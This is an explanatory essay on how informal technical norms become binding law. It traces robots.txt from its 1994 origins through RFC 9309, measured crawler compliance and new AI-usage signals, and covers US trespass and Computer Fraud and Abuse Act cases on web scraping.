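# How informal technical norms become binding law, from robots.txt to AI safety commitments

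## What does it take for an informal technical norm to become law?

An informal technical norm is a practice that engineers or companies follow by convention rather than legal duty. The internet depends on many of them. Since the 1990s, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, to stay out of some or all of a site. A newer example in artificial intelligence is the safety frameworks published by the companies that build the most capable models, which set out how the companies test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them.

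An informal technical norm becomes law when courts, regulators or legislatures attach legal consequences to breaking it. Some norms never reach that point. Robots.txt has partly made this transition over three decades. AI safety commitments are much newer, but by 2025 lawmakers in California and the European Union had begun to write some of them into law.

### Norms, standards, soft law and binding law

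A norm can exist without being written down. It becomes a technical standard once a recognised body writes it down as a specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organisation, publishes many of the standards that let computers exchange data. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) explains that a standard describes how to do something for those who want to do it, and that the IETF does not attempt to mandate its use or "to police its usage". The IETF asks only that people who claim to follow a standard do so in the way the document describes.

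Legislators use "standard" in much the same sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standardisation body "with which compliance is not compulsory". Trade lawyers use a separate term for compulsory specifications. Teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) call them technical regulations and distinguish them from standards only by whether a producer has to comply.

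Soft law is the wider category of written commitments, codes and guidelines that are meant to guide conduct but are not themselves enforceable. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists among its AI examples ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how organisations manage AI), private certification programmes, and the AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Such instruments have appeared faster than binding laws, and there are now so many that they overlap and compete. A company's published safety policy is soft law too. Binding law consists of rules whose breach allows a court or an agency to impose a consequence.

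There are ordinary reasons to begin with soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, survey research on agreements between states and report that soft instruments are easier to negotiate and leave more room to learn under uncertainty. Hard instruments make a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, but for the same reason the parties bargain over them fiercely and at length. Much of this plausibly applies to companies too. A developer that does not yet know which safety tests work will be reluctant to accept a duty to run a particular one.

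### Three measures of how hard a rule is

In 2000, Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, proposed measuring the hardness of a rule along three dimensions: obligation, precision and delegation. Soft law begins where an arrangement is weak on at least one of them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the full definitions. Legal positivists, as Shaffer and Pollack describe them, reject the idea that law comes in degrees. They hold that a rule either binds or does not, so "soft law" is close to a contradiction.

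Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds someone, so others can judge that person's conduct using the procedures and arguments of law. Drafters can weaken it by degrees with escape clauses, conditions, or verbs such as "endeavour". It is weakest when the parties expressly deny any intention to be bound.

Precision means the rule leaves little room for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. Delegation means a third party, such as a court, arbitrator or agency, has authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes over it.

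The three can vary independently. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all of them because it is binding and unambiguous, and courts and officials apply it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but gives almost no authority to any outside judge. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding.

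Abbott and colleagues put technical standards in the same class as the Helsinki accord, with low obligation, high precision and low delegation. This helps explain why technical norms are so convenient to turn into law. Engineers have already written the rules, often more precisely than a legislature would. Lawmakers need only add a duty to follow them and someone to judge breaches, and they can do both without changing the specification. Treaties, by contrast, often become binding before they become precise. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and the detailed rules came two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

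A vague rule can still be hard law if a strong court applies it. Abbott and colleagues contrast "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" with "do not drive recklessly". A legislature sets the speed limit in advance, whereas courts decide what counts as reckless afterwards, case by case. (Lawyers call the second kind of rule a "standard", which is nearly the opposite of a technical standard.) National legal systems can use phrases such as "due care" because established courts define them more exactly over the years through precedent.

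Two cautions apply when the scale is used for companies instead of treaties. First, Abbott and colleagues deliberately define hardness by a rule's features and not its effects, so a soft norm may have nearly universal compliance and a hard one very little. A vaguer rule can even restrain people more. In their example, drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour, and who take "drive slowly" to mean 10 less than usual, will go slower under that instruction than under a limit of 55. Second, delegation is a different problem for companies. Disputes between states often lack a court with power over them, but a country usually has one already, and the difficulty is finding a legal ground on which it can hear the complaint. Hardening a company norm therefore mainly requires creating an obligation.

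Shaffer and Pollack sensibly reconcile the view that law can be harder or softer by degrees with the positivist view that a norm either binds or does not. People who draft a commitment choose how hard to make it, but a judge who later has to enforce it must decide whether it binds. Shaffer and Pollack add that a non-binding text can still influence how a judge reads a binding one. A soft norm does not have to become law. Abbott and Snidal write that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but often preferable on its own terms.

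### Six legal routes

A legal obligation can come from a company's own public statement. For example, a company might say on its website that "we test every model before release" and then release a model without testing it.

On its own, the sentence is soft on all three measures. The company addressed it to nobody in particular and named no one to judge breaches. It is also only partly precise, because "every" and "before release" are clear enough, but "test" could mean a month of expert examination or an afternoon's trial. Six legal routes could still give the sentence, or the practice behind it, some force.

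| Legal route | How the norm gains force | Who can enforce it | What the breaker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of notice or refusal | It helps to prove what someone knew, or that an owner had said no, under a law that already exists | Whoever can sue or prosecute under that law | The remedies of that law, sometimes heavier for a knowing breach |
| Contract | The parties make it a term of their agreement | The other party | Damages, loss of the deal, occasionally an order to perform |
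| Deception | A company tells the public that it follows the norm, and does not | Consumer-protection authorities; under some laws, misled customers or competitors | Orders to stop, refunds, civil penalties |
| Standard of care | A court treats it as a sign of what a careful company does | The person whom the carelessness harmed | Damages |
| Reference in a statute | A legislature requires the practice, or accepts it as a way to show compliance | The authority that the statute names, sometimes private parties | Statutory fines and orders |
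| Condition of market access | A gatekeeper admits only those who follow it | A licensing body, a product-safety authority or a large buyer | Exclusion from the market, or a lost sale |

The routes differ a good deal in what has to happen, besides the skipped test, before anyone can act.

Evidence of notice or refusal has legal effect only through some other law. Suppose the untested model exposes a customer's private files, and a privacy statute punishes companies more severely when they knew of a risk. The sentence on the website creates no duty under that statute, but it helps the customer show that the company understood why testing mattered. Similarly, refusing entry with a "keep out" sign does not create the law of trespass, but it makes it hard for an intruder to argue that he thought he was welcome.

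The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a contract as "an agreement between parties that imposes legally binding obligations". Someone who has only read the company's website usually has no agreement with it, and so no contract to enforce. If a bank buys access to the model and the bank's lawyers copy the website's promise of a test into the purchase agreement, the bank can sue for its losses when the company skips the test. Other people the model may harm generally cannot sue under that agreement.

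The deception route does not require an agreement. A consumer-protection authority could argue that customers chose the model partly because they believed the company had tested it. This resembles the IETF's view that nobody has to follow a standard, but anyone who claims to follow it should do so. However, a competitor that never promised to test anything has made no false statement, and the company itself can reduce its legal exposure by deleting its promise before it releases the next model. Deception law therefore gives companies some reason to stay silent, unless another rule requires them to speak.

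The standard of care is part of negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with harm caused by carelessness. An injured person would argue that a reasonable developer tests its models, and would point to the company's own statement and to similar practice elsewhere in the industry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists evidence of due care among the uses lawyers have for soft law. Its example is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme in which organisations publish accounts of how they manage AI risks. A court can read these accounts, which can help a company that kept its word and damage one that did not. A competitor that made no such statement can also be found negligent if testing has become ordinary practice. But the injured person has to show that the failure to test caused the harm, and it may be hard to prove that a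 test nobody ran would have found the fault.

A reference in a statute removes most of these hurdles. If a legislature orders developers to publish a testing policy and follow it, skipping a promised test is itself a violation, and the regulator doesn't need to find a victim, a misled customer or a contract. A law can also refer to a standard without making it mandatory. In the EU, a European standards organisation writes a "harmonised standard" at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade. A company may still prove its compliance in some other way, but that can be expensive. The same brief reports that businesses often face costly third-party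 assessments where harmonised standards are missing.

This presumption usefully separates codes with legal weight from merely voluntary ones. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses it this way, excluding opt-in codes with no governmental issuer unless adherence creates a formal presumption of conformity with a binding duty already in force. A code that anticipates a future statute does not qualify.

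A norm can be enforced through market access without a lawsuit. A public health service could buy models only from developers that hand over their test results, and the invented company would lose the sale. Licensing works the same way, with higher stakes. The *Mapping* survey generally classes supervisory agencies' stated expectations as soft law because it goes by formal status rather than practical effect. But a bank whose supervisor can withdraw its licence has good reason to treat such an expectation as an order.

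### Court rulings and EU legislation

A civil lawsuit in the United States begins with a complaint, which sets out the alleged wrongs and the relief the plaintiff wants. The defendant often replies with a motion to dismiss. Laizure, in *When can you file a Rule 12(b)(6) motion to dismiss?*, gives the test that North Carolina courts apply: whether the allegations, "if treated as true", support a claim under some legal theory. Federal courts apply a similar test but also require the allegations to be plausible. In the invented case, the judge would decide at this stage only whether the law offers a remedy if the company skipped the test, not whether the company did skip it. If the company loses the motion, the case continues, with nothing yet proved against it. If the company wins, the type of dismissal determines whether the plaintiff can sue again. As the U.S. Courts glossary defines the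 terms, dismissal "with prejudice" prevents an identical lawsuit, while dismissal "without prejudice" allows the plaintiff to file again.

Plaintiffs who win may receive money (damages) or a court order requiring someone to do something or stop doing it (an injunction). The St. Lucie Clerk's glossary entry *Permanent injunction* distinguishes permanent injunctions from temporary relief such as preliminary injunctions. Judges grant preliminary injunctions while a case is still running, based partly on who is likely to win, so they carry less weight as statements of the law.

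A precedent binds a judge only if it comes from a higher court in the same hierarchy. Other decisions are at most persuasive, so the judge may adopt or reject their reasoning. For example, a federal trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on questions of federal law, but may disagree with an appeals court in New York or with another trial judge. A norm can thus have legal force in one part of the country and none in another until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter.

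In the EU, the main distinction is between regulations and directives. A regulation binds in its entirety across the Union, according to the European Union's *Types of legislation*. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to reach it. The EU's 2019 copyright reform is a directive, so its effect depends partly on 27 national versions. The AI Act is a regulation, so companies can read their duties directly from its text.

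## How does robots.txt work, and why did crawlers follow it?

Robots.txt began as a fix for crawlers that were overloading servers when the web was much smaller. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (The Web Robots Pages, 1994) reports that in 1993 and 1994 some crawlers swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others triggered scripts that had side effects, such as recording a vote. Servers of the time could handle little traffic. Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, describes a crawler that crashed his site with 170 requests in a row.

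In February 1994 Martijn Koster, who worked at the British company Nexor, proposed that every site keep a text file at a fixed address, listing the parts that crawlers should avoid. This required no change to servers, browsers or the web's protocols. In *Important*, Koster (1994) told a mailing list of web developers that the main crawler authors already favoured the idea. By 30 June most crawler authors on a second mailing list had agreed on a text, which they described as "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, in *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) reported that most crawlers in operation either used the file already or would soon. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the convention was fairly precise, with no obligation and no delegation.

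It remained a convention for 28 years. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, recommended that a standards body take over any future version, and he wrote a draft specification the same year, but it never became a standard. Programmers filled the gaps in the 1994 text in different ways. In July 2019 Google, working with Koster and others, submitted a new draft to the IETF. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) put the number of websites relying on the file at about half a billion. The IETF published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309. (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the IETF's name for its published specifications.)

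*RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." This is legally relevant because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises access to a computer without authorization. Site owners who must keep crawlers out need a real access control, such as a login. *RFC 9309* also warns that listing a path in robots.txt makes it easier to find, since anyone can read the file.

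RFC 9309 describes its rules as ones that crawlers are "requested to honor". A June 2022 draft (IETF, 2022) still said "expected to obey", so the wording became softer in the last months before publication. RFC 9309 contains many "MUST" instructions, but it is as voluntary as other IETF standards.

### A sample file

An invented site, example.org, might publish this at example.org/robots.txt:

```
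# Crawler rules for example.org
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment for human readers, and crawlers skip it. "User-agent: *" opens a group of rules for every crawler that has no group of its own. "Disallow: /archive/" is a request that those crawlers not fetch any address whose path starts with /archive/. The "Allow" line makes an exception for the free part of the archive. Both rules match example.org/archive/free/story.html, so the longer one applies, whatever their order. The 1994 version had "Disallow" but not "Allow".

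The last two lines concern GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. Every path starts with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers the whole site.

A crawler with its own group follows that group and ignores the general one. If the owner changed the last line to "Disallow: /photos/", GPTBot could fetch the entire archive, which the owner probably didn't want.

A crawler that follows RFC 9309 requests robots.txt before it fetches pages, and its next step depends on the server's reply:

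- If the file arrives, the crawler looks for its own name, then for the "*" group. It may fetch any address that no rule matches.
- If the server replies that the file is unavailable, for example because it does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything.
- If the server fails or cannot be reached, the crawler has to treat the whole site as off limits. After a long outage, for example 30 days, it may act as if the file did not exist.

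The crawler can keep a copy of the file but should normally fetch a new one within 24 hours.

Under these rules, all crawling is permitted unless the site's owner says otherwise. The procedure also relies on crawler operators being honest, because a crawler supplies its own name with each request and its operator can easily give a false one.

### Why search engines complied, and what AI training changed

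In 1995, Koster gave two reasons why crawlers followed the standard: it was easy to implement, and crawler authors faced "considerable public pressure" to comply. A crawler only had to fetch one short file per site and compare addresses with a list. The pressure came from a small community. Crawler authors shared a mailing list, and Koster kept a public list of active crawlers, so someone whose program crashed a server would probably get complaints.

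Following robots.txt also helped the crawlers. Some sites generated endless pages, each linking to a page one level deeper, and a crawler could waste days there. Owners could use robots.txt to steer crawlers away from these pages.

Once search engines became businesses, they also had a commercial reason to follow robots.txt. Site owners let them copy pages, and the search engines sent visitors in exchange. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) attributes the file's success to this mutual benefit and to voluntary compliance by the major search companies. Neither side had much to gain by breaking the arrangement, because an owner who barred Google lost readers and a search engine that ignored the file gained mostly pages that their owners did not want people to find.

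AI training disrupted this exchange. A developer copies a page to train a model, and the model may later answer a question that would once have brought the page's owner a visitor. *The text file that runs the internet* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a *Verge* article of the same name, which describes a common view of AI as "all take and no give". Owners now have less reason to let crawlers in, but developers have more reason to crawl anyway, because models generally improve with more data and a disallowed page may be exactly the kind they want.

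AI search products that link to their sources still send sites some visitors, so the change is not uniform. Large developers therefore publish separate crawler names for separate purposes. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three for OpenAI: GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for fetching a page at a user's request. Google instead offers the name Google-Extended, which site owners can use to refuse some AI uses without affecting what Google's search crawler fetches.

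Blocking crawlers by name in robots.txt only works if site owners know the names, and new crawlers keep appearing. It also fails when a developer trains on a collection someone else crawled, such as Common Crawl.

### How often crawlers comply

The best controlled evidence comes from Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Every two weeks, they changed the robots.txt file on a busy website at their own institution, Duke University. The baseline file restricted almost nothing. In the next version, they asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, using a common instruction that is not part of RFC 9309. Another limited most bots to a single directory, and the strictest barred most bots from every page.

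Kim and colleagues measured compliance with the delay as the share of gaps between a bot's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the stricter files, they measured the share of a bot's requests that went to permitted addresses, which always included robots.txt itself. They then compared each score with the bot's score on the same measure under the baseline file. In the table, 1 means full compliance, and busier bots count for more.

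| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | No pages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers (which analyse search rankings) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Fetchers | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
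| Headless browsers (browsers without a screen, common in scraping) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules become stricter. Average compliance does fall, but a bot that was already slow scores well on the delay rule even if it never reads the file. In tests of each bot against its own baseline, only six became significantly more compliant when the file set a crawl delay, compared with twelve when it barred every page. A complete ban therefore seems to have changed more behaviour than the averages suggest.

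The low score for search engines may also be misleading, because some of the apparent violations may have been permitted visits. The two strictest files exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and Bingbot, at the institution's request, and it is unclear whether the averages by type leave them out. Four search crawlers without an exemption, from Coc Coc, Huawei, Semantic Scholar and Seznam, scored between 0.93 and 1.00 when the file barred every page.

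Differences between companies are easier to interpret. When robots.txt put every page off limits, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 1.00. ByteDance, which had not promised to respect the file, scored 0.03 with its Bytespider crawler. Apple had promised to respect it, but Applebot scored 0.04. In an earlier and much smaller test, which Kim and colleagues cite, six AI bots complied as promised, while Bytespider, again without a promise, did not comply.

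In each of the two strictest trials, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, although RFC 9309 recommends keeping a copy for no more than a day.

Impostors using other bots' names could account for some violations. Kim and colleagues found a few requests from unexpected networks under each of 18 bot names, but usually too few to explain much. These findings cover named bots on one university site in early 2025. A scraper disguised as an ordinary browser would not appear in the table under its own name.

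### How many sites block AI crawlers

Whether a site blocks AI crawlers depends heavily on how much it has to lose. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a large share of leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler by the end of 2023. Other researchers they cite found that restrictions rose quickly during 2023 and 2024 on sites that supply common training datasets.

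Their own survey covers companies that mostly want attention. On 7 October 2026 they read the robots.txt files of a random sample of business-software and financial-technology startups backed by the US investor Y Combinator. Of 569 sites with a usable result, 18 (3.2%) blocked at least one AI training crawler and 3 (0.5%) blocked an AI search crawler. Fifteen blocked a training crawler while allowing every AI search crawler, which is possible because the two kinds of crawler have separate names.

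Sites often name a crawler in robots.txt without blocking it. GPTBot appeared by name in 98 of the files, but only 11 sites blocked it. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI search. They say their figures do not apply to publishers or the wider web.

### Newer signals

Robots.txt governs whether a crawler fetches a page, but its syntax cannot limit what happens to the copy. Koster noticed a version of this problem in 1996, when site owners were using "Disallow" both to stop crawlers from fetching some pages and merely to keep others out of search indexes. Several groups have since proposed ways to state preferences about how copies are used.

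Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic for many sites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025. A site owner adds a line to robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". A third label, "ai-input", covers feeding a page to a model that is composing an answer. The line leaves the "Allow" and "Disallow" rules unchanged. In October 2026, Mehri and colleagues found a Content Signals line on 26 of the 569 sites they examined (4.6%).

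The TDM Reservation Protocol covers only text and data mining. Its main field, "tdm-reservation", is set to 1 if the owner reserves the mining rights and 0 otherwise. A second field can link to a policy with licence terms. Owners can put these fields in a file on the server, in the headers that accompany a page, or in the page itself. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a final version in February 2024, but such groups do not issue official W3C standards.

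Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets site owners use robots.txt to set terms for the use of their content, including a price. A "License" line points to a file containing the terms, for example free use with attribution, or payment for each crawl or each use in an AI answer, but the line itself cannot make anyone pay. The RSL Collective, the organisation behind RSL, released version 1.0 in December 2025.

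The IETF is behind schedule in its attempt to produce a common vocabulary. It set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 with a deadline that summer. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the response to the group's last call for comments, in September, was not what the group expected. According to slides for the November IETF meeting, the last call had failed and the chairs wanted to move the target to August 2026. By March 2026, the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, as recorded in minutes from the IETF (2026).

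*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), still a draft at the end of August 2026, proposes a "Content-Usage" line that site owners can place in robots.txt or send with an individual page. With "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", an owner would let a crawler fetch the page but ask its operator not to train on it. Changing the preference later would not affect copies the crawler already holds.

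*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses, training generative models and search. Keller and Thomson note that the working group has not agreed on the text. Their definition of search excludes AI-written summaries, so an owner would have no label for the use that Cloudflare calls "ai-input". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

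Keller and Thomson intend the vocabulary for use both in countries where a stated preference creates legal duties and in those where it does not. They leave the recipient "a choice whether to follow" the preference. The group posted another version of the vocabulary in September. The IETF's mailing-list archive (2026) shows that on 6 November the group was still preparing for a meeting that month and polling members about another in February 2027. The EU has its own process for choosing which opt-out protocols to recognise.

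Some people who remember the beginning of robots.txt want the IETF to stop working on AI terms for it. Kahle (2025), in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, argues that adding these terms would invite legislators to make the file binding. Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, and has dealt with robots.txt for 30 years. In his experience, a technician often adds a rule to solve a temporary problem and nobody removes it. He recalls a deputy librarian at the Library of Congress who could not get a block on public-domain material removed from the library's own website, although the block violated library policy.

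That is a good reason not to read every old "Disallow" line as a deliberate refusal. It applies less to a line that blocks GPTBot by name, and perhaps more to a Content-Signal line, since Cloudflare has said it will add those to the robots.txt files it manages for customers.

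## Did US courts treat unwanted crawling as trespass or as unauthorized computer access?

US courts have treated unwanted crawling as both trespass and unauthorized computer access, at different times. In 2000, a federal judge in California stopped a crawler because it was probably trespassing on a website's servers. He treated the site's robot exclusion notice as part of the evidence that the owner had refused permission. Three years later, the state's highest court made trespass claims much harder to win without damage to a computer system. Website owners came to rely more on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. Since 2021, courts have also limited the use of the CFAA against crawlers, especially for pages that anyone can open.

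Trespass and unauthorized computer access both depend partly on whether the owner permitted the visit, so a robots.txt file can matter to either claim. But each claim also requires something besides the owner's refusal, and courts decided most of the cases on that additional requirement.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is a claim against someone who intentionally interferes with another person's chattel, meaning a movable possession such as a horse, a car or a server. Urwin and Wagman, two lawyers writing about California law, recall its nickname, the "little brother of conversion". Conversion covers interference so serious that the defendant may owe the full value of the property, while a defendant liable for trespass pays only for the impairment or loss of use. Plaintiffs rarely used the tort until the late 1990s, when they began to apply it to computers.

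Trespass to chattels, unlike trespass to land, requires proof of harm. A landowner can sue a stranger who walks across a field and does no damage. The owner of a chattel may use reasonable force to prevent harmless meddling but cannot sue over it. A plaintiff who complains about access to a computer system therefore has to prove that the defendant intentionally interfered with the system without authorization and that this caused damage.

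The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stated this test in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), still the best-known crawling case. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many auction sites at once, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. In April 1999, eBay allowed Bidder's Edge to crawl its site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. Their main disagreement was over whether Bidder's Edge would search eBay only when a user made a query, as eBay wanted, or continually copy the listings into its own database.

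The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped listing eBay's auctions at eBay's request. Bidder's Edge resumed that autumn, after it learned that rival sites were listing them. eBay sent a letter that called the crawling a trespass, then blocked 169 internet addresses that Bidder's Edge seemed to be using. Bidder's Edge continued crawling through proxy servers, which made its requests appear to come from elsewhere.

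Judge Ronald Whyte rejected Bidder's Edge's argument that nobody can trespass on a public website. He wrote that eBay's servers were private property, which eBay let the public use on conditions. The robots exclusion standard helped eBay, because the site "explicitly notifies automated visitors that their access is not permitted". Bidder's Edge knew about the convention. In a 1997 email, more than a year before its site opened, its co-founder Kimbo Mundy wrote that "well-behaved robots are still expected to check the robots.txt file".

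Still, eBay had also refused Bidder's Edge access by telephone and letter, and had blocked it. The judge noted that these express warnings made it irrelevant whether Bidder's Edge had accepted eBay's user agreement. The warnings would probably have made a robots.txt file unnecessary too.

eBay had more difficulty showing damage. Both sides agreed that the crawler made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay estimated that this was up to 1.53% of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge said no more than 1.11%. eBay could not connect the crawling to any failure of its systems, and said this was partly because Bidder's Edge had wiped the relevant server logs. An eBay witness knew of no user complaints about slowdowns caused by sites like Bidder's Edge. eBay calculated damages of between $45,323 and $61,804 by charging Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's total running costs, but identified no extra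 expense caused by the crawler.

Judge Whyte was persuaded that if he let Bidder's Edge continue, other companies would copy it, and together they might slow or crash eBay's site. He was unimpressed by eBay's comparison of the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots checking prices in a competitor's shop. For the comparison to work, he wrote, the robots would have to be less than 2% of the customers and be invisible to the rest.

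One of eBay's experts asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies crawled the site as Bidder's Edge did. At the rates in dispute, they would add a serious burden of between a third and three-fifths to the load. Another expert said that "only a few more" companies with "rude robots", meaning robots that ignored the robots exclusion standard, would bring eBay to its knees. This is much less convincing, since six crawlers the size of Bidder's Edge's would have made up about 9% of the load. But the norm also let eBay present crawlers that ignored robots.txt as a separate and growing danger, since the major search engines appeared to respect it.

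The judge also reasoned that even a small amount of crawling, without any copycats, deprived eBay of some of its own capacity, which Bidder's Edge had no legal right to use. Every request uses some capacity, so on this reasoning almost any crawling after a refusal would be a trespass, and a robots.txt file would be close to an enforceable order.

Judge Whyte granted a preliminary injunction that barred Bidder's Edge from using automated programs to copy eBay's auction database without written permission. The companies settled in 2001, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning, but a federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar prediction about copycats in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004).

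### Actual harm becomes the test

A federal judge in Los Angeles took a narrower view of trespass in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*. Tickets.com used a crawler to collect event details from Ticketmaster's public pages, and sent customers to those pages for tickets it did not sell itself. In 2000 the judge dismissed an early version of the trespass claim because he thought copyright law displaced it. In March 2003 he ruled for Tickets.com on the trespass claim because Ticketmaster had not shown that the crawler interfered with the operation of its computers. He declined to follow the courts that had treated the mere use of a crawler as enough.

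Three months later, the California Supreme Court decided *Intel v. Hamidi*, which concerned email rather than crawling. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its workers. Intel told him to stop, and he evaded its attempts to block him. Intel had clearly refused permission, but its computers had worked normally throughout.

The court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. It held that an electronic message is not a trespass to chattels if it neither damages the receiving computer system nor impairs its functioning. Intel complained that its staff had lost working time reading and discussing the emails, but the majority did not consider this an injury to Intel's interest in its computers. Temporary use of a processor or storage was not enough without measurable loss.

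The majority could accept *eBay* as a case about threatened overload, but not the broader reasoning that any use of another's capacity is itself an injury. After *Hamidi*, a California website owner with a clear robots.txt file still needed evidence that the crawler had impaired its system, or was likely to, to prove trespass. Trespass is state law, and courts in other states may require less, but many of the companies that fight over crawling are in California.

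More recent litigation by X Corp., the owner of the social network X, shows how much a trespass claim depends on evidence of harm. X sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) reports that a federal judge dismissed X's claims, including trespass, in May 2024. X had not alleged that Bright Data harmed its servers, and The Hindu quotes the judge as saying that breaking X's terms "does not itself state a claim for trespass". X then added details of server impairment to its complaint, though its refusal to allow scraping was no clearer than before. According to Internet Cases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case*, the judge allowed the trespass claim to proceed, along with a contract claim based on the same impairment.

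### Access without authorization

The CFAA looked more promising for owners who could not show that a crawler had slowed their systems. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and so obtains information. The law covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue, usually if they can show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

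Loss under the CFAA, unlike damage in a trespass claim, includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and finding out what happened. A company could thus spend $5,000 investigating a crawler that had never impaired its servers and have a loss to plead. *Hamidi* made that difference more useful to plaintiffs, but they had already been using the CFAA against crawlers. eBay had included a CFAA claim in its own lawsuit, which Judge Whyte never needed to decide, and an appeals court had applied the law to a scraper in 2001.

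The statute does not define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide whether an owner withholds authorization by building a barrier, sending a letter, publishing terms, or perhaps adding a line to robots.txt.

In *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, based its finding on a confidentiality agreement. EF sold student tours. Some of its former employees founded Explorica and hired a firm, Zefer, to write a program that copied EF's prices from its public website so that Explorica could charge less. One founder had signed a confidentiality agreement with EF, and the program relied on what he knew about EF's tour codes. The court held that Explorica had probably exceeded its authorized access by using that knowledge. It also counted as a loss the more than $20,000 that EF had paid consultants to check its website.

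Zefer had signed no such agreement, and its separate appeal came closest to giving robots.txt a role under the CFAA. The trial judge had asked whether EF would reasonably have expected people to scrape its site. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), the First Circuit rejected that test as too vague. The court said a public website's owner could establish a lack of authorization with an explicit statement restricting access and, with rare exceptions, should say exactly what it forbids. The injunction still applied to Zefer, but only because a party that knows of an injunction may not help someone else break it.

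A "Disallow" line seems to count as an explicit statement, since it is public, names the paths it covers, and sits where crawler operators know to look. If other courts had adopted the First Circuit's suggestion and applied it to robots.txt, ignoring the file could have become a federal offence, even though the people who wrote the convention said nobody enforced it.

### Letters, blocks and passwords

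Courts in California instead gave weight to refusals that an owner sent to a particular company. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), 3Taps had copied classified ads from Craigslist's public site and republished them. Craigslist sent 3Taps a letter ordering it to stay away and blocked its internet addresses, but 3Taps got around the block by using other addresses. The judge refused to dismiss the CFAA claim. He reasoned that an owner who opens a website to everyone can still withdraw permission from one visitor, and that 3Taps knew Craigslist had done so.

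The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for private accounts in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a service that brought a person's social networks together in one place. Users let it log in to their Facebook accounts, and it used that access to promote itself through Facebook messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power, which switched IP addresses and carried on. The court held that the users' permission may have been enough at first, but not after Facebook expressly withdrew its own. It also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

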